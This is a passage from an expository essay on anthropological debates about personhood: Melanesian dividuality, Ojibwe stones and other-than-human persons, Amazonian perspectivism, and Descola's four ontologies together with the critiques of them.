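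In *Partible penitents*, Mosko argued that Robbins and others had misread such converts. On his account, Melanesian Christians give up parts of their persons and receive in return parts that God, Jesus, Mary or the Holy Spirit have detached from themselves. For example, a convert might give away her sins in confession and take in the Holy Spirit. Mosko, who had worked with the North Mekeo of Papua New Guinea, thought that conversion had been so quick because these exchanges resembled older ones. In *Unbecoming individuals*, Mosko (2015) extended the argument to the early church and to Luther and Calvin. He concluded that Christians had always been dividuals, unlike the modern secular individual who owns himself.

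Robbins answered that many Melanesians see the coming of Christianity as the start of a new era in their history, and that Mosko's account ignores this. He also said that the change included a real struggle with individualism, which had been poorly developed in Melanesia before. The Urapmin's distress supports him more than their statements about history, which may repeat what missionaries taught. If the new kind of person were only outwardly different from the old, it is hard to see why becoming one should be so difficult. Also, if giving up one's sins counts as detaching a part of oneself, as Mosko argues, almost any heartfelt dealing with another being might count, and the term would do little to identify what is distinctive in Melanesia.

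The Auhelawa can mourn in either way and disagree about which to use. In the Christian way, which they call *masele* ("light"), hosts and visitors eat the same food. Nobody incurs a debt, because people are not divided into sides. Schram attended two feasts where people could not agree on which kind it was.

The first followed the death of a Catholic woman in August 2004. Her eldest son, a prosperous storekeeper, announced a prayer, a burial and a shared meal, which implied that there would be no exchange. The gravediggers still ate apart, as custom required. At a second meal on the Monday, men from another lineage arrived blowing a conch. They brought a pig and baskets of yams, and planted a tall pole hung with more yams in the middle of the village, turning the son's Christian meal into an exchange. Schram asked him what was happening. "I don't know," he said, half joking. "I'm a bit scared!"

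At the second feast, in January 2006, a lineage planned to put a cement headstone on the grave of a Protestant pastor. The hosts and visitors argued about whether to give gifts, and then the wooden frame for the cement did not fit, although the workers had measured the grave carefully. Everyone agreed that the dead man was offended. He had asked his children to mourn him only in the Christian way. The next morning both sides went to the cemetery, prayed for his forgiveness, and later ate together. They reached Christian unity by treating a dead kinsman as someone with a claim on them, as the older custom does.

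Schram concluded that the individual and the dividual are frames that people use to make sense of what they and others are doing. He had lived there for only about three months when the first feast took place, and his companions kept pointing out its traditional side, so he may have heard more of one reading than of the other. But the gift with the conch and the son's surprise do not depend on their commentary.

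### A different being or a different description

Replying to reviewers of her book, Strathern (1992) said that she had tried to imagine what an indigenous analysis of social life might look like. She never claimed to have found a different kind of human being, and she called her contrast between gift and commodity economies a deliberate fiction for examining Western habits of thought. Her "Melanesia" was based mainly on Hagen, a district in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, though her evidence also included other anthropologists' writings. She also recognized that people have separate bodies, since she wrote about men who beat women and about the pain of the person beaten.

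The evidence favours treating "dividual" as a description. The Auhelawa switch between describing people as dividuals and as individuals during a single feast, which they could hardly do if these were different kinds of being. The same human beings and selves are present throughout, and each feels their own hunger. But a person's claims and duties depend partly on how their community describes them, so a new description can change what they owe. For example, the storekeeper's lineage owed a pig by the end of a meal he had planned so that nobody would owe anything.

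## Animals, spirits and stones as persons

In many societies people have social dealings with animals, spirits, winds and stones as well as with other humans. The American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell called such beings other-than-human persons. He drew the idea from fieldwork among the Ojibwe of the Berens River, which flows into Lake Winnipeg in Canada.

*A. Irving Hallowell’s research on the Ojibwe animism* (Żerkowski, 2020) describes communities of some 900 people who still lived almost entirely by hunting and fishing. Hallowell made seven or eight summer trips there between 1930 and 1940, each lasting one to eight weeks. He relied heavily on his guide and translator William Berens, a chief who had grown up in a Christian household but remembered the older ceremonies.

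### Some stones are alive

In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, Hallowell (1960) recalls asking an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and said, "No! But some are." Żerkowski (2025), in *Hallowellowska antropologia kultury odżibuejskiej wobec kategorii żywotności w anishinaabemowin*, a Polish article on Hallowell and Ojibwe grammar, identifies the old man as Alec Keeper. In a version Hallowell wrote in the mid-1930s, Keeper says only "Some are". Hallowell changed the details each time he told the story, so the exact wording is not very reliable, but in both versions Keeper does not say that all stones are alive.

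Hallowell thought that the Ojibwe, like him, did not see stones in general as alive. But they allowed that a particular stone might be, and they judged this by experience. Keeper said that his father, while leading a ceremony of the Midewiwin, a healing society, got up, walked around the lodge and began to sing, and a big round stone rolled along the path behind him. Keeper said that he saw this several times and that others saw it too. He also gave Hallowell a smooth pebble about two inches long and advised him to keep it in a tin box because it might run away.

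### Which stones are persons

In Hallowell's account of the Ojibwe, a stone can be alive without being a person. A person has an enduring inner part, or soul, and an outward form that may change. Persons are aware of themselves, understand speech and act by their own will, so nobody can wholly predict what they will do. They also exchange gifts. A powerful being may appear in someone's dream and offer a "blessing", a share of its power, and whoever accepts takes on obligations in return, such as a taboo. Berens once dreamed that the *memegwesiwag*, dwarfs who live in river banks, offered him the power to cure people with medicine, but as a Christian he never took it up.

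Hallowell did not expect every person to have all these abilities to the same degree. Among humans, only powerful sorcerers can change form. Many animals can't either, and he remarked that the mole is not in the same class as the bear.

The best candidate for personhood among the stones is a boulder that a white trader dug up in his potato patch. The trader sent for John Duck, who led a local ceremony, and suggested that the stone must belong to Duck's ceremonial lodge. Duck, displeased, bent down and quietly asked the boulder whether it had ever been there. He said it answered no. By his account it passed the test of speech and apparently remembered its own past, though nobody reported that it changed form or gave anything. Hallowell concluded only that Duck treated the stone as a person, not that the Ojibwe regard such stones as persons in general.

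The stone that followed Keeper's father does not count as a person, because Hallowell understood its movement as a display of the father's power, not as something the stone chose to do. There is even less reason to count an ordinary stone by the path, since nobody has seen it do anything.

A healing stone owned by Keeper's son John is harder to classify. In a dream, the Great Turtle told John where to find it. He twice lent it to sick people overnight, and each time it was back in his pocket in the morning. That sounds like a stone acting for itself, but John also told Hallowell that he could make it move, which sounds like the rolling stone. He did not demonstrate this. Hallowell never saw a stone move, and several of his stories come from men whose standing as healers depended on such powers. This weakens the stories as evidence about stones more than as evidence about persons, because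 a community can treat a stone as a participant in its life whatever the stone does.

### What animate nouns show

Ojibwe grammar seems to offer a quick way to tell who counts as a person. Ojibwe, like other Algonquian languages, divides nouns into two classes that linguists call animate and inanimate. The class determines the plural ending and the form of the verb. Nouns for humans, animals and spirits are animate, but so are those for stones, pipes, kettles and raspberries. Nouns for strawberries, flowers and grass are inanimate. Paul Le Jeune, a French Jesuit, introduced these labels in 1634 to describe the language of the Innu.

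Outsiders have drawn mistaken conclusions about people's beliefs from these noun classes. In 1825 William Keating reported that the Ojibwe thought kettles had souls, probably because the Ojibwe word for kettle is grammatically animate. Edward Tylor, who brought the term "animism" into anthropology in 1871, used the report to support his theory that early religion consisted of belief in souls and spirits.

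The linguist Joseph Greenberg argued in 1954 that speakers' behaviour could not predict which nouns were animate. He said it would be different if they had a shrine to the raspberry and treated the strawberry as nothing special. In 1976 Regna Darnell and Anthony Vanek proposed that Cree, a related language, classes things as animate if they have power. They argued that thorny bushes have power because they can protect themselves and their fruit. This explains the raspberry, but a notion of power broad enough to include thorns could probably be stretched to cover most other nouns that are hard to explain. Amy Dahlstrom, who studied the Fox language, concluded in 1995 that power explains many animate nouns, but that we cannot infer from a noun being animate that speakers believe the thing has power.

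Mary Black, who worked with Ojibwe speakers in the 1960s, asked them directly which things were alive, and their answers did not follow the grammatical class of the nouns. Similarly, the German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is neuter, but German speakers do not conclude that girls have no sex. An animate noun is therefore very weak evidence that anyone regards the thing as a person. A change of class would be stronger evidence. The linguist Charles Hockett suggested that a speaker may switch an inanimate noun to animate when the thing behaves like a human or a spirit in a story.

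Black also doubted that the Ojibwe have a category of persons. The nearest word she found, *bemaadiziwaad*, means roughly "those who are living". Depending on the context, it can refer to humans alone or to all living things. She thought Hallowell had introduced the class of persons because he needed a heading for both humans and the beings close to them. In her view, the Ojibwe rank living things by power, and they often can't tell how much power a being has until later.

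Her objection is strong against the claim that the Ojibwe have a concept that matches the English word "person". It is weaker against the claim that they treat some stones and animals as persons, since people can question a boulder or keep a promise to a spirit without having a word that covers both. But if power is a matter of degree, there may be no sharp line between the beings with whom the Ojibwe have social relations and other beings.

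### Relating before classifying

Hallowell described a world with other-than-human persons in it but did not explain how people come to live in such a world. Nurit Bird-David tried to explain this in a 1999 article based on her work with the Nayaka of India. She focused on beings the Nayaka call *devaru*, which she translated as "superpersons". She argued that people come to regard something as a person by dealing with it socially, rather than by first deciding that it is one. She compared such persons to Strathern's dividuals, since their relationships make them what they are. She later preferred the word "relatives", because audiences kept hearing "person" as "human".

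Harvey (2017), in *If Not all Stones Are Alive*, interprets Keeper's answer in a similar way, suggesting that any stone might in theory be alive but that only some have active relationships with particular humans. Harvey has done much to popularise the "new animism", which defines animists by how they relate to other beings rather than, as Tylor did, by a belief in souls. One of his examples is the Zuni prayer-stick, which becomes a person through the gifts that go into making it, including gifts from the turkey and the eagle.

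Duck's conversation fits this approach well, because he spoke to the boulder before he knew whether he had any connection with it. Another Ojibwe case fits it badly. A party planning to camp on Birch Island found fresh tracks near the shore, took them for the Giant Frog's, and left at once. They had never dealt with this creature, but they knew from stories what it was and how dangerous it could be. So the Ojibwe may relate to a stone before classifying it, since they have few fixed expectations about stones, but classify first when they encounter signs of a monster they have heard about since childhood.

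Harvey goes further and holds that a being becomes a person by acting as local etiquette requires. The *windigo*, a cannibal giant that the Ojibwe believe they must kill, is a problem for this view because Hallowell counted it as a person although it respects no etiquette. Harvey allows that persons need not be good, but then good conduct can't be what makes them persons. Żerkowski regards Harvey's animism as partly a moral programme and points out that Hallowell based personhood on a lasting soul as well as on social relations.

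### Do animists see persons everywhere?

The anthropologist Diamond Jenness wrote that, for the Ojibwe, all objects have life. Hallowell replied that if this were true, it would be puzzling that their language has inanimate nouns. This argument from grammar is weak, for the reasons Black and Dahlstrom gave, but Keeper's answer independently supports Hallowell's conclusion.

The Yukaghir, who hunt in Siberia, also count only some living things as people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, an elderly hunter, Vasili Shalugin, told the anthropologist Rane Willerslev that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. Stones, skis and food products are alive too, he said, but they are not people because they can't move by themselves. Some Yukaghir explain the difference by saying that everything has a shadow soul, but people also have a heart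 soul, which makes them move and grow, and a head soul, which makes them breathe. The French anthropologist Philippe Descola likewise defines animism by an inner life that humans share with other beings whose bodies differ from theirs.

The Yukaghir and the Ojibwe exclude things from personhood in different ways. Shalugin's rule covers whole kinds of thing, so no stone could be a person, whereas Keeper judged stones one at a time. A rule like Shalugin's is usually easy to apply to something new, though a snowmobile would be a difficult case because it moves but does not grow. Under Keeper's approach, nobody could say whether a snowmobile is a person until someone had some experience of it.

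Of the people in the encyclopedia's examples, urban shamans in Stockholm come closest to finding life everywhere, since they hold that everything is alive and full of "Spirit". They live in a largely secular city and took up their practice by choice, so their belief may owe more to a rejection of modern materialism than to any older animist tradition.

### Thirty-three societies compared

Studies of single peoples cannot show how common or how old such ideas are. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (Peoples, Duda and Marlowe, 2016) addressed both questions by comparing 33 hunter-gatherer societies. Twenty-eight came from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of societies that anthropologists use for worldwide comparisons. Each of these got less than 10% of its food from farming and less than 10% from herding, and none hunted on horseback. The researchers added the other five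 to improve the geographical balance.

The researchers used ethnographers' descriptions and existing codes to record whether each society had animism, belief in an afterlife, shamans, ancestor worship and a high god (an all-powerful creator). They also recorded whether ancestors or high gods were active in human affairs. They then built a family tree of the 33 populations from 301 published trees based on genes and languages, and estimated when its branches split.

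They then used the tree to work backwards. If two closely related populations both have shamans, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors had them too. Repeating this step for every branch gives an estimate for the population at the root. Peoples and colleagues concluded that animism was the oldest trait, already present in the last common ancestors of all the societies. Belief in an afterlife emerged later, followed by shamanism and ancestor worship. Belief in ancestors or high gods who intervene in human affairs was absent at the start.

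The finding about ancestors matters for personhood because a dead grandfather who exists somewhere but does nothing takes no part in social life. If the reconstruction is right, people thought that animals and thunder affected their lives before they thought the same of their dead relatives. But the method works best for traits that populations pass to their descendants, and neighbours can also borrow beliefs. The researchers acknowledge this, though they cite evidence that religious ideas can be surprisingly stable.

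The study supports the claim that animism is very old, but not the claim that early humans saw persons everywhere. The researchers defined animism as a belief that all natural things have intentions or a vital force and can influence human lives. Keeper would not have agreed that this is true of all stones, and Shalugin said that stones were alive but denied that they were people. The researchers also coded animism only as present or absent, so a society that sees life in every pebble gets the same score as one that sees it in a few.

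### Belief, practical stance or metaphor

It is also unclear what people mean when they call a bear "grandfather". They may literally believe that the bear understands them. They may treat the bear as a person for practical reasons, because a hunter who thinks of his prey as someone with aims and suspicions can better anticipate its movements. Or they may be using a metaphor, as sailors do when they call a ship "she".

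These readings lead to different expectations about behaviour. A metaphor doesn't commit people to acting on it and can't turn out to be false, so people using one would have no reason to change their plans or check their facts. But the party on Birch Island gave up a campsite. And when an Ojibwe boy said he had seen a Thunder Bird, one of the giant birds that make thunder, his parents accepted his story only after a man who had dreamed of the bird confirmed the description. Their doubt makes sense if they thought there was a fact to establish. Hallowell denied that Ojibwe dealings with such persons were metaphorical.

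The evidence that comes closest to supporting a symbolic reading concerns a granite boulder that had belonged to Berens's great-grandfather Yellow Legs, a Midewiwin leader. When Yellow Legs tapped it with a new knife, its mouth was said to open so that he could take out a bag of medicine. Berens told Hallowell that people did not worship the stone, but respected it as they respected his Queen Victoria medal, which they saluted as a symbol of the queen. When he said this, the boulder had already lost its powers, and he was speaking to an outsider who might have taken him for an idolater.

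Treating animals as persons seems to be more than a hunting technique, because people also treat things they don't hunt as persons. Shalugin's list of people includes trees and rivers, and the Ojibwe treat thunder as a person. The treatment also continues after the hunt. The Eveny, another Siberian people, take a child on the hunt to attract an animal that will pity the child, so that an adult can make the kill. Afterwards the hunter tells the animal's spirit that it came of its own free will and begs it not to harm him. Bringing the child might be pure technique, but the animal is already dead when the hunter makes his plea, so the plea makes most sense if he fears revenge.

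Yukaghir jokes seem to be evidence against a literal belief in spirits. After killing a bear, hunters are supposed to mislead its spirit about who killed it. One old hunter was cawing like a raven as he removed a dead bear's eyes when his companion called out to the bear that its killer was really a man, and gave the man's full name. The old hunter was briefly shocked, then burst out laughing. On another occasion, hunters bowed to a plastic doll, fed it fat and blood, and explained that they were just having fun. Willerslev suggested that people who laugh at their spirits may not take animism very seriously.

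The jokes are weaker evidence for Willerslev's view than they seem. The joke about the bear is funny only if the bear might hear it, and the old man's moment of shock suggests he thought it might. People also joke about employers and policemen without doubting that they exist. The hunters said that without laughter there would be no luck, so laughing may be one way they deal with the spirits. The doll is better evidence, because the hunters knew they had bought it as a toy.

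Any claim that people hold these beliefs literally also has to account for how they leave questions open. Black found that the Ojibwe she worked with spoke only about what they had experienced themselves and expected other people's accounts to differ. They might not know what they had met until much later. For example, someone who found a dead pelican might conclude, once a storm had come, that it had been a Thunder Bird. People who reason this way hold literal beliefs, but about particular events, so an outsider who asks for a general doctrine about stones or birds is likely to get an answer like Keeper's.

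The same habit of looking for someone responsible appears where no spirit is involved. When a forest burned in 1940, Ojibwe who had adopted many Canadian ways blamed a German spy. Like a story about a sorcerer, their explanation held a person responsible, and they evidently meant it literally.

To choose between the readings with more confidence, an observer would need to know what people do when a mistake would have serious consequences and nobody is watching, and whether they wait for a reply when they speak to an animal or a stone. Hallowell's notes rarely include such details. He regretted that, apart from Duck's case, they did not record whether anyone had spoken to the stones.

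## Perspectivism and Descola's four ontologies

The Ojibwe and Yukaghir cases are about how humans see animals. Many Amazonian peoples also hold views about how animals see humans and themselves. In *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism* (1998), the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro gathered reports of such views from many Indigenous peoples and argued that they share one logic, which he called perspectivism.

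### The jaguar's beer

When a human sees a jaguar lapping up blood, the jaguar sees itself as a human drinking manioc beer, which people in the region brew for feasts. Vultures see the maggots in rotting meat as grilled fish, and tapirs see a muddy waterhole as a great ceremonial house. Each kind of animal sees its own fur, feathers or claws as ornaments or tools, and its own group as a society with chiefs, shamans and ceremonies. Viveiros de Castro takes "see" literally in most of these reports, meaning that the jaguar perceives beer rather than merely comparing blood to it.

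Animals do not see humans as human, however. The Matsiguenga of Peru hold that the moon, snakes and jaguars see people as tapirs or peccaries (wild pigs), because people eat those animals. Prey animals see a human hunter as a spirit or a predator. Normally, only shamans can see an animal as it sees itself and then return safely to the human point of view.

### A word that works like "I"

Ethnographers had reported two things about Indigenous Americans that seemed to conflict. Many groups call themselves by a word meaning "people" or "real humans", as if their neighbours were less than fully human, yet they also credit jaguars and peccaries with human souls.

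Viveiros de Castro's solution is that the words ethnographers translate as "human being" work less like nouns than like pronouns. *Masa*, a word of the Makuna of Colombia, means "people". It refers to humans when humans use it of themselves, and such a word would refer to peccaries if peccaries did the same. Depending on the conversation, it can also mean the speaker's close kin, the local group, all humans or every being with a soul. He thinks such words became fixed as tribal names largely because ethnographers wrote them down that way. Most of the other tribal names in the literature came from neighbours, and many were insults.

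On Viveiros de Castro's account, a being is human to those who have the same kind of body, so which beings count as human depends on who is looking. A man in the forest counts people as human but not jaguars, while a jaguar counts jaguars but not people. The English word "compatriot" works similarly. A French woman applies it to the French and a Japanese man applies it to the Japanese, and neither is mistaken.

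The man and the jaguar apply the same rule but reach different answers because the rule refers to whoever is applying it. Unlike the two sisters dividing a cake, they have nothing to argue about.

Having a soul does not depend on the observer in this way. Whatever has a soul can have a point of view, and Viveiros de Castro counts whatever has a point of view as a subject. A hunter who says that peccaries are people is saying that they are subjects, and he can believe this while seeing only a pig in front of him. "Person", meaning a being with a soul, therefore applies to the same beings whoever is looking, while "human", meaning "one of us", applies to different beings depending on the observer.

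The hunter's belief affects what people eat and how they prepare it. People in some Amazonian societies refuse to eat certain animals. Before they eat others, a shaman has to remove the animal's standing as a subject, for example by turning its meat into plant food. If the shaman neglects this, the animal's spirit may prey on the eater, who falls ill. Viveiros de Castro compares this fear that the animal being eaten might have been human with the worry in European philosophy that another human body might have no mind like one's own.

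People can also lose their standing as humans. In a typical story, a man alone in the forest meets what looks like an animal or another person, and it speaks to him. If he answers, he accepts the position of "you" to its "I", and he may turn into a being of its kind. The dead are no longer human either, because they have lost their human bodies, and a number of Amazonian peoples say they become animals.

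### One culture and many natures

Relativism, as anthropologists usually understand it, supposes one nature and many cultures. A devout Hindu and a Texan rancher look at the same cow, but one sees a sacred animal and the other sees beef. Perspectivism reverses this by supposing one culture and many natures, which Viveiros de Castro calls multinaturalism. In this view, jaguars and humans both hunt, hold feasts, drink beer and go to war, but the jaguar's beer is what humans see as blood.

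Viveiros de Castro attributes this difference in perspective to the body. By "body" he means a set of habits and capacities more than an anatomy: what a being eats, how it communicates, and whether it lives alone or in a group. All souls are alike, so without different bodies they would all see the same things. This would explain why Amazonian peoples care so much about food and ornament, which on this view help to make a body human. The Piro of Peru, for instance, say that eating "real food" makes them different from white people. The idea also fits the many stories in which animals take off their skins like clothes. Viveiros de Castro compares such a skin to a diving suit, which lets the wearer function under water, rather than to a carnival mask, which hides the wearer.

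He applies the same idea to a story by the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, set in the Greater Antilles soon after the Spanish arrived. Spanish commissions were investigating whether the natives had souls, while the natives were drowning white captives and watching to see whether the corpses rotted. In Viveiros de Castro's reading, the Spanish never doubted that the natives had bodies. The natives took it for granted that the Spanish had souls, as animals and spirits do, and wanted to know whether their bodies were human or those of spirits, which do not rot. Lévi-Strauss used the story as a parable, so it is weak evidence of how either side reasoned, but it shows that people can judge whether a stranger is one of them by the soul or by the body.

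Multinaturalism goes further than the reports require. The claim that what humans see as blood is beer to the jaguar seems to presuppose one liquid that both are looking at. The same woman can be one man's sister and another man's wife, and both are matters of fact. Being beer could likewise be a relation between a liquid and whoever drinks it, which would require only one world. Viveiros de Castro resisted this reading in a later article, *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation* (2004). He argued that "manioc beer" means the same to a jaguar as to a human but refers to something else, and that a translator should preserve this difference rather than look for a common referent. Fieldwork can't settle the question, because everything ethnographers know about what jaguars see comes from humans.

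### The Achuar and their in-laws in the forest

The French anthropologist Philippe Descola came to a similar view through fieldwork with the Achuar, who live in the upper Amazon in Ecuador and Peru. In *Être au monde* (2014), a book of dialogue in French with Ingold, he recalls that he went there to study how a people relates to nature. Within a few months he decided he could not describe the Achuar as a society adapting to an environment, because they credited plants and animals with souls and dealt with them as persons.

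In *Beyond Nature and Culture*, Descola (2013) tells of Chumpi, an Achuar hunter whose wife had been bitten by a snake. Chumpi had just fired a shotgun into a troop of woolly monkeys, killing several and wounding others, and he concluded that a spirit who protects the game had sent the snake to punish him. He explained that the monkeys and toucans the Achuar hunt are people. They marry properly, talk among themselves and listen to what humans say, and a hunter owes them the respect he owes his relatives by marriage. Chumpi said the jaguar is also a person, but a solitary killer that respects nothing.

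Chumpi was explaining his own misfortune and blaming himself for it, so his words are better evidence than a recital of doctrine would be. They also suggest that the Achuar judge persons by how sociable they are. The Achuar do not count everything as a person. In their view, most fish and insects have no soul, and neither do pebbles.

### Two questions and four answers

Descola turned such cases into a scheme for comparing all societies, which he summarised in a lecture, also called *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2006). He imagines someone who knows nothing about the world and is aware only of having an inner life, which Descola calls interiority, and a body that can act, which he calls physicality. This person can ask of any other being whether its inner life is like his own and whether its body is. The answers can combine in four ways, and Descola calls each combination an ontology, a basic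 way of sorting what exists.

| | Body like mine | Body unlike mine |
|---|---|---|
| **Inner life like mine** | Totemism (the Nungar of Australia) | Animism (the Achuar) |
| **Inner life unlike mine** | Naturalism (the modern West) | Analogism (ancient China) |

In animism, each species forms its own society. The Achuar tribe contains only Achuar persons, the peccary tribe only peccary persons and the toucan tribe only toucan persons, and all of them have similar institutions. So a hunter and his prey relate to each other as members of neighbouring peoples, with rules that both sides understand.

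Totemism groups humans with animals. The Nungar of south-west Australia consisted of two halves, whose names mean roughly "catcher" and "watcher" and whose emblems were the White Cockatoo and the Crow. Human catchers supposedly had round faces, curly hair and a passionate temperament, while watchers were stocky, hairy, secretive and vindictive. The catchers' half also included eagles, pelicans, snakes, mosquitoes and whales. An Aranda man of the kangaroo totem, from central Australia, looked at a photograph of himself and said, "this one is exactly like me; as is a kangaroo".

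Analogism starts from the idea that everything differs from everything else, if only slightly. Ancient Chinese thinkers spoke of ten thousand essences and looked for resemblances that would connect them, especially to prevent or treat illness. In analogism, a human being is also a collection of components, some of which lie outside the body. Descola also finds analogism among the Tzotzil and Tzeltal of southern Mexico. Many of their communities consist of an upper and a lower half, each of which includes land, people and spirits. The upper half is senior, just as each "elder" mountain has a "younger" one beside it, and the saints' statues in the church are paired in the same way. A person's standing comes from their place in this ranked whole.

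Naturalism is the reverse of animism. Since Darwin, educated Westerners have accepted that their bodies are continuous with those of other animals, but they think mind, language and moral conscience set humans apart. Descola sees a clear sign that they put these traits above physical likeness in their refusal to count the species biologically closest to humans as persons.

The four combinations are less tidy than the table suggests. A catcher would answer yes to both questions about a whale, but a watcher would answer no to both, which is the combination that defines analogism. So the questions strictly classify pairs of beings, and classifying a whole society also requires judging how the likenesses are spread across it. In a summary of his teaching at the Collège de France, Descola describes totemism as likeness divided into separate blocks of humans and non-humans. He adds that the four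 types are a general model, not a classification of actual societies.

Descola also allows that anyone can use all four ontologies. A Parisian might plead with her cat and read her horoscope, but naturalism would still be her main way of understanding the world. This is sensible, but it makes the scheme hard to refute, because any case that doesn't fit one ontology can be called a mixture.

### Sahlins and the case for a single animism

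Marshall Sahlins used such mixtures to argue against the scheme. In *On the ontological scheme of Beyond nature and culture*, he accepted that Descola's four patterns exist but denied that they are equally basic. He argued that animism, totemism and analogism all treat other beings as human-like persons and differ only in how they organise them. He calls Amazonian animism communal, because all humans there have much the same relations with all the non-human persons. He calls Aboriginal Australian animism segmentary, because each clan or section has its own non-human kin. Hawaiian animism is hierarchical in his terms, because the great gods contain everything else, so that humans, images and natural phenomena are among a god's "myriad bodies".

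His best evidence is an Aranda story about red kangaroos and their aunts, the mulga parrots. By day the parrots' calls warn their kangaroo nephews that hunters are coming. At night both take human form, and the aunt brings her nephew water in a skin bag. In the morning the hunters see the bag as a patch of ground where kangaroos have licked for water. Like the jaguar's beer, the bag looks different to humans and animals, but this story comes from a society that Descola uses as an example of totemism. The Manambu of Papua New Guinea, who also have totemic clans, told the anthropologist Simon Harrison that a certain tree was really a man, and that living people could not see him because their eyes were not clear.

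Descola replied in *The grid and the tree* that Sahlins had confused three levels of analysis: how people identify beings, how they group them, and how they relate to them. This is a fair objection to the labels "communal", "segmentary" and "hierarchical", which describe groupings. It does not answer the example of the Manambu tree, because saying that a tree is a man identifies what the tree is. But Sahlins knew of only two or three stories like the one about the parrots in the main collection of Aranda traditions, and he granted that they might represent a minor strand.

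If Sahlins is right, three of Descola's four types share one idea of what can be a person, and only naturalism differs. Even naturalism may not differ much, since Sahlins follows Viveiros de Castro in noting that Westerners readily personify ships, nations and institutions when they are not thinking scientifically. He also mentions corporations, which have freedom of speech as legal persons. But people can speak of a bank as if it had intentions without really believing that it does, while Chumpi's guilt about the monkeys was clearly more than a way of speaking.

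### Ingold and the split between inner and outer

The British anthropologist Tim Ingold (2016) objects to the two questions themselves. *A Naturalist Abroad in the Museum of Ontology* argues that nobody can ask them without already thinking of a consciousness inside and a physical world outside. That division defines naturalism, so in his view one of the four types has supplied the framework for all of them. He likens Descola's book to a museum chest of drawers in which three drawers hold masks, bones and instruments of magic, and the fourth holds the plans for the chest.

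Ingold also claims that the scheme does not settle where naturalism belongs. Psychologists say that all humans have the same kind of self, and biologists say that bodies vary endlessly across species and individuals. Naturalism could therefore be the view that inner lives are alike and bodies are different, which is Descola's formula for animism. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the psychologists' claim is only about humans. A human and a chimpanzee are still similar in body and different in mind, as Descola says.

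He is more convincing about animals. Descola suggested that discovering an inner life like ours in other animals would breach the "citadel of naturalism". But Darwin credited earthworms with some intelligence, the early anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan thought beavers built with a plan in mind, and neither man gave up the scientific outlook. Naturalists can evidently disagree about which creatures have minds while agreeing that a mind is something inside a creature.

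Ingold thinks that, among people whom anthropologists call animists, the words ethnographers translate as "soul" refer to a current of life that runs through everything, and that a living being is like an eddy in a stream, which nobody can separate from the water. If he is right, the Achuar and a modern biologist are not giving different answers to the same question, because the question makes sense only to the biologist.

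Descola defends the distinction by arguing that it did not originate in Europe. He regards the European division of mind from body as a local version of a contrast that people draw everywhere. As evidence, he says that no known people thinks of an ordinary living person as only a mind, and that no one thought of a person as only a body until materialist theories of consciousness appeared in the late twentieth century. Ingold answers with another possibility, that people might not separate mind and body in the first place. Descola continued the exchange in *Biolatry*, whose subtitle describes Ingold's approach as a surrender of understanding. Ingold's *Rejoinder to Descola's 'Biolatry'* lists what still divides them, including whether people can know the world directly rather than through mental schemes.

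The Amazonian evidence partly supports both sides. Viveiros de Castro reports that souls there are not immaterial and that the spirits of the dead have a special kind of body, which fits Ingold's view. Chumpi's reasons for calling monkeys people were also about conduct, such as marrying properly and listening. But stories of a human form beneath an animal skin do distinguish what a being is like to itself from how it looks to others. Ingold would say that ethnographers have imposed this distinction on the stories, but he has little fieldwork to support his own reading of them.

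### Turner and Ramos on Amazonian peoples

Specialists on Brazil have also criticised perspectivism. In *The Crisis of Late Structuralism* (2009), Terence Turner, an American anthropologist who worked with the Kayapo of central Brazil for decades, disputed its reading of myth. Viveiros de Castro holds that in Indigenous American myths all beings were originally human and animals later lost their humanity, while humans are, in his words, "those who continue as they have always been". Turner replied that the humans in these myths change too. In the Kayapo story of cooking fire, the jaguar owns fire and the bow, while people have no way to cook. People steal the fire and learn to make it, and the jaguar has eaten meat raw ever since.

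The story supports Viveiros de Castro's claim that animals once lived as humans do, but not his claim that humans simply stayed as they were. The jaguar once lived much as people live now, with a bow and roast meat, but the first people did not. Turner reads the myth as an account of how humans came to have culture, which puts it closer to the European idea of a rise from nature than perspectivism allows.

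Alcida Rita Ramos, a Brazilian anthropologist who worked with the Sanumá, a Yanomami people, argued more broadly in *The Politics of Perspectivism* (2012) that perspectivism forces very different peoples into one model. She also thought it has little to offer Indigenous people in their political struggles, because it focuses more on an elegant system of thought than on their lives.

Viveiros de Castro had already conceded part of the first charge. He wrote that perspectivist ideas are unevenly developed, that they usually concern only some species, chiefly big predators and the main game animals, and that some peoples deny that present-day animals are conscious. He cites the Matsiguenga and the Araweté for perspectivist ideas, but also among peoples who deny animals some spiritual quality. He called his contrast with the West perhaps "too symmetrical to be more than speculative". Still, the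 same article refers throughout to "Amerindian thought" in the singular.

On the second charge, the article cites dozens of ethnographies but does not name a single Indigenous speaker. Hallowell, by comparison, presents Keeper and Berens as individuals with their own motives and doubts. Viveiros de Castro could answer that he was analysing ideas, as a historian can analyse the doctrine of the Trinity without interviewing parishioners. That is reasonable, but it makes perspectivism mainly an account of doctrine and myth. We can learn more about how an ordinary villager judges the peccary in front of him from one person like Chumpi than from several myths.

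### What every human is supposed to share

Despite their interest in difference, both theories assume that people everywhere have much in common. Descola's scheme works only if every human being can tell inner life from body. He thinks this ability is probably innate and cites developmental psychology in support. Like Boas and Hallowell, he also appeals to the words for "I" and "you", which he believes all languages have. Ingold objects that nobody could check every language and that one exception would refute the claim. He adds that infants develop a sense of self in the company of others rather than starting out with a finished one. Descola's comparison would still work if the ability developed in everyone, although the ability would not then be innate in the sense he suggests.

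Viveiros de Castro finds common ground in the positions that pronouns mark. Anyone can be an "I", address a "you" and treat something as an "it". In his account, the soul corresponds to "I" and the body of another species to "it", while the voice in the forest is dangerous because it addresses the hearer as "you". Descola imagines a subject who reasons outwards from his own case, whereas Viveiros de Castro doesn't think that Amazonians start from themselves and project human qualities onto jaguars. But both assume that every human being experiences being a subject and can attribute that experience to other beings, whatever their shape.

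Neither of them tested these assumptions on living people. An experimenter could do so by asking separately about thoughts and bodily needs and comparing the answers. The Vezo made this kind of distinction in their answers about the dead man.

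## When a newborn becomes a person

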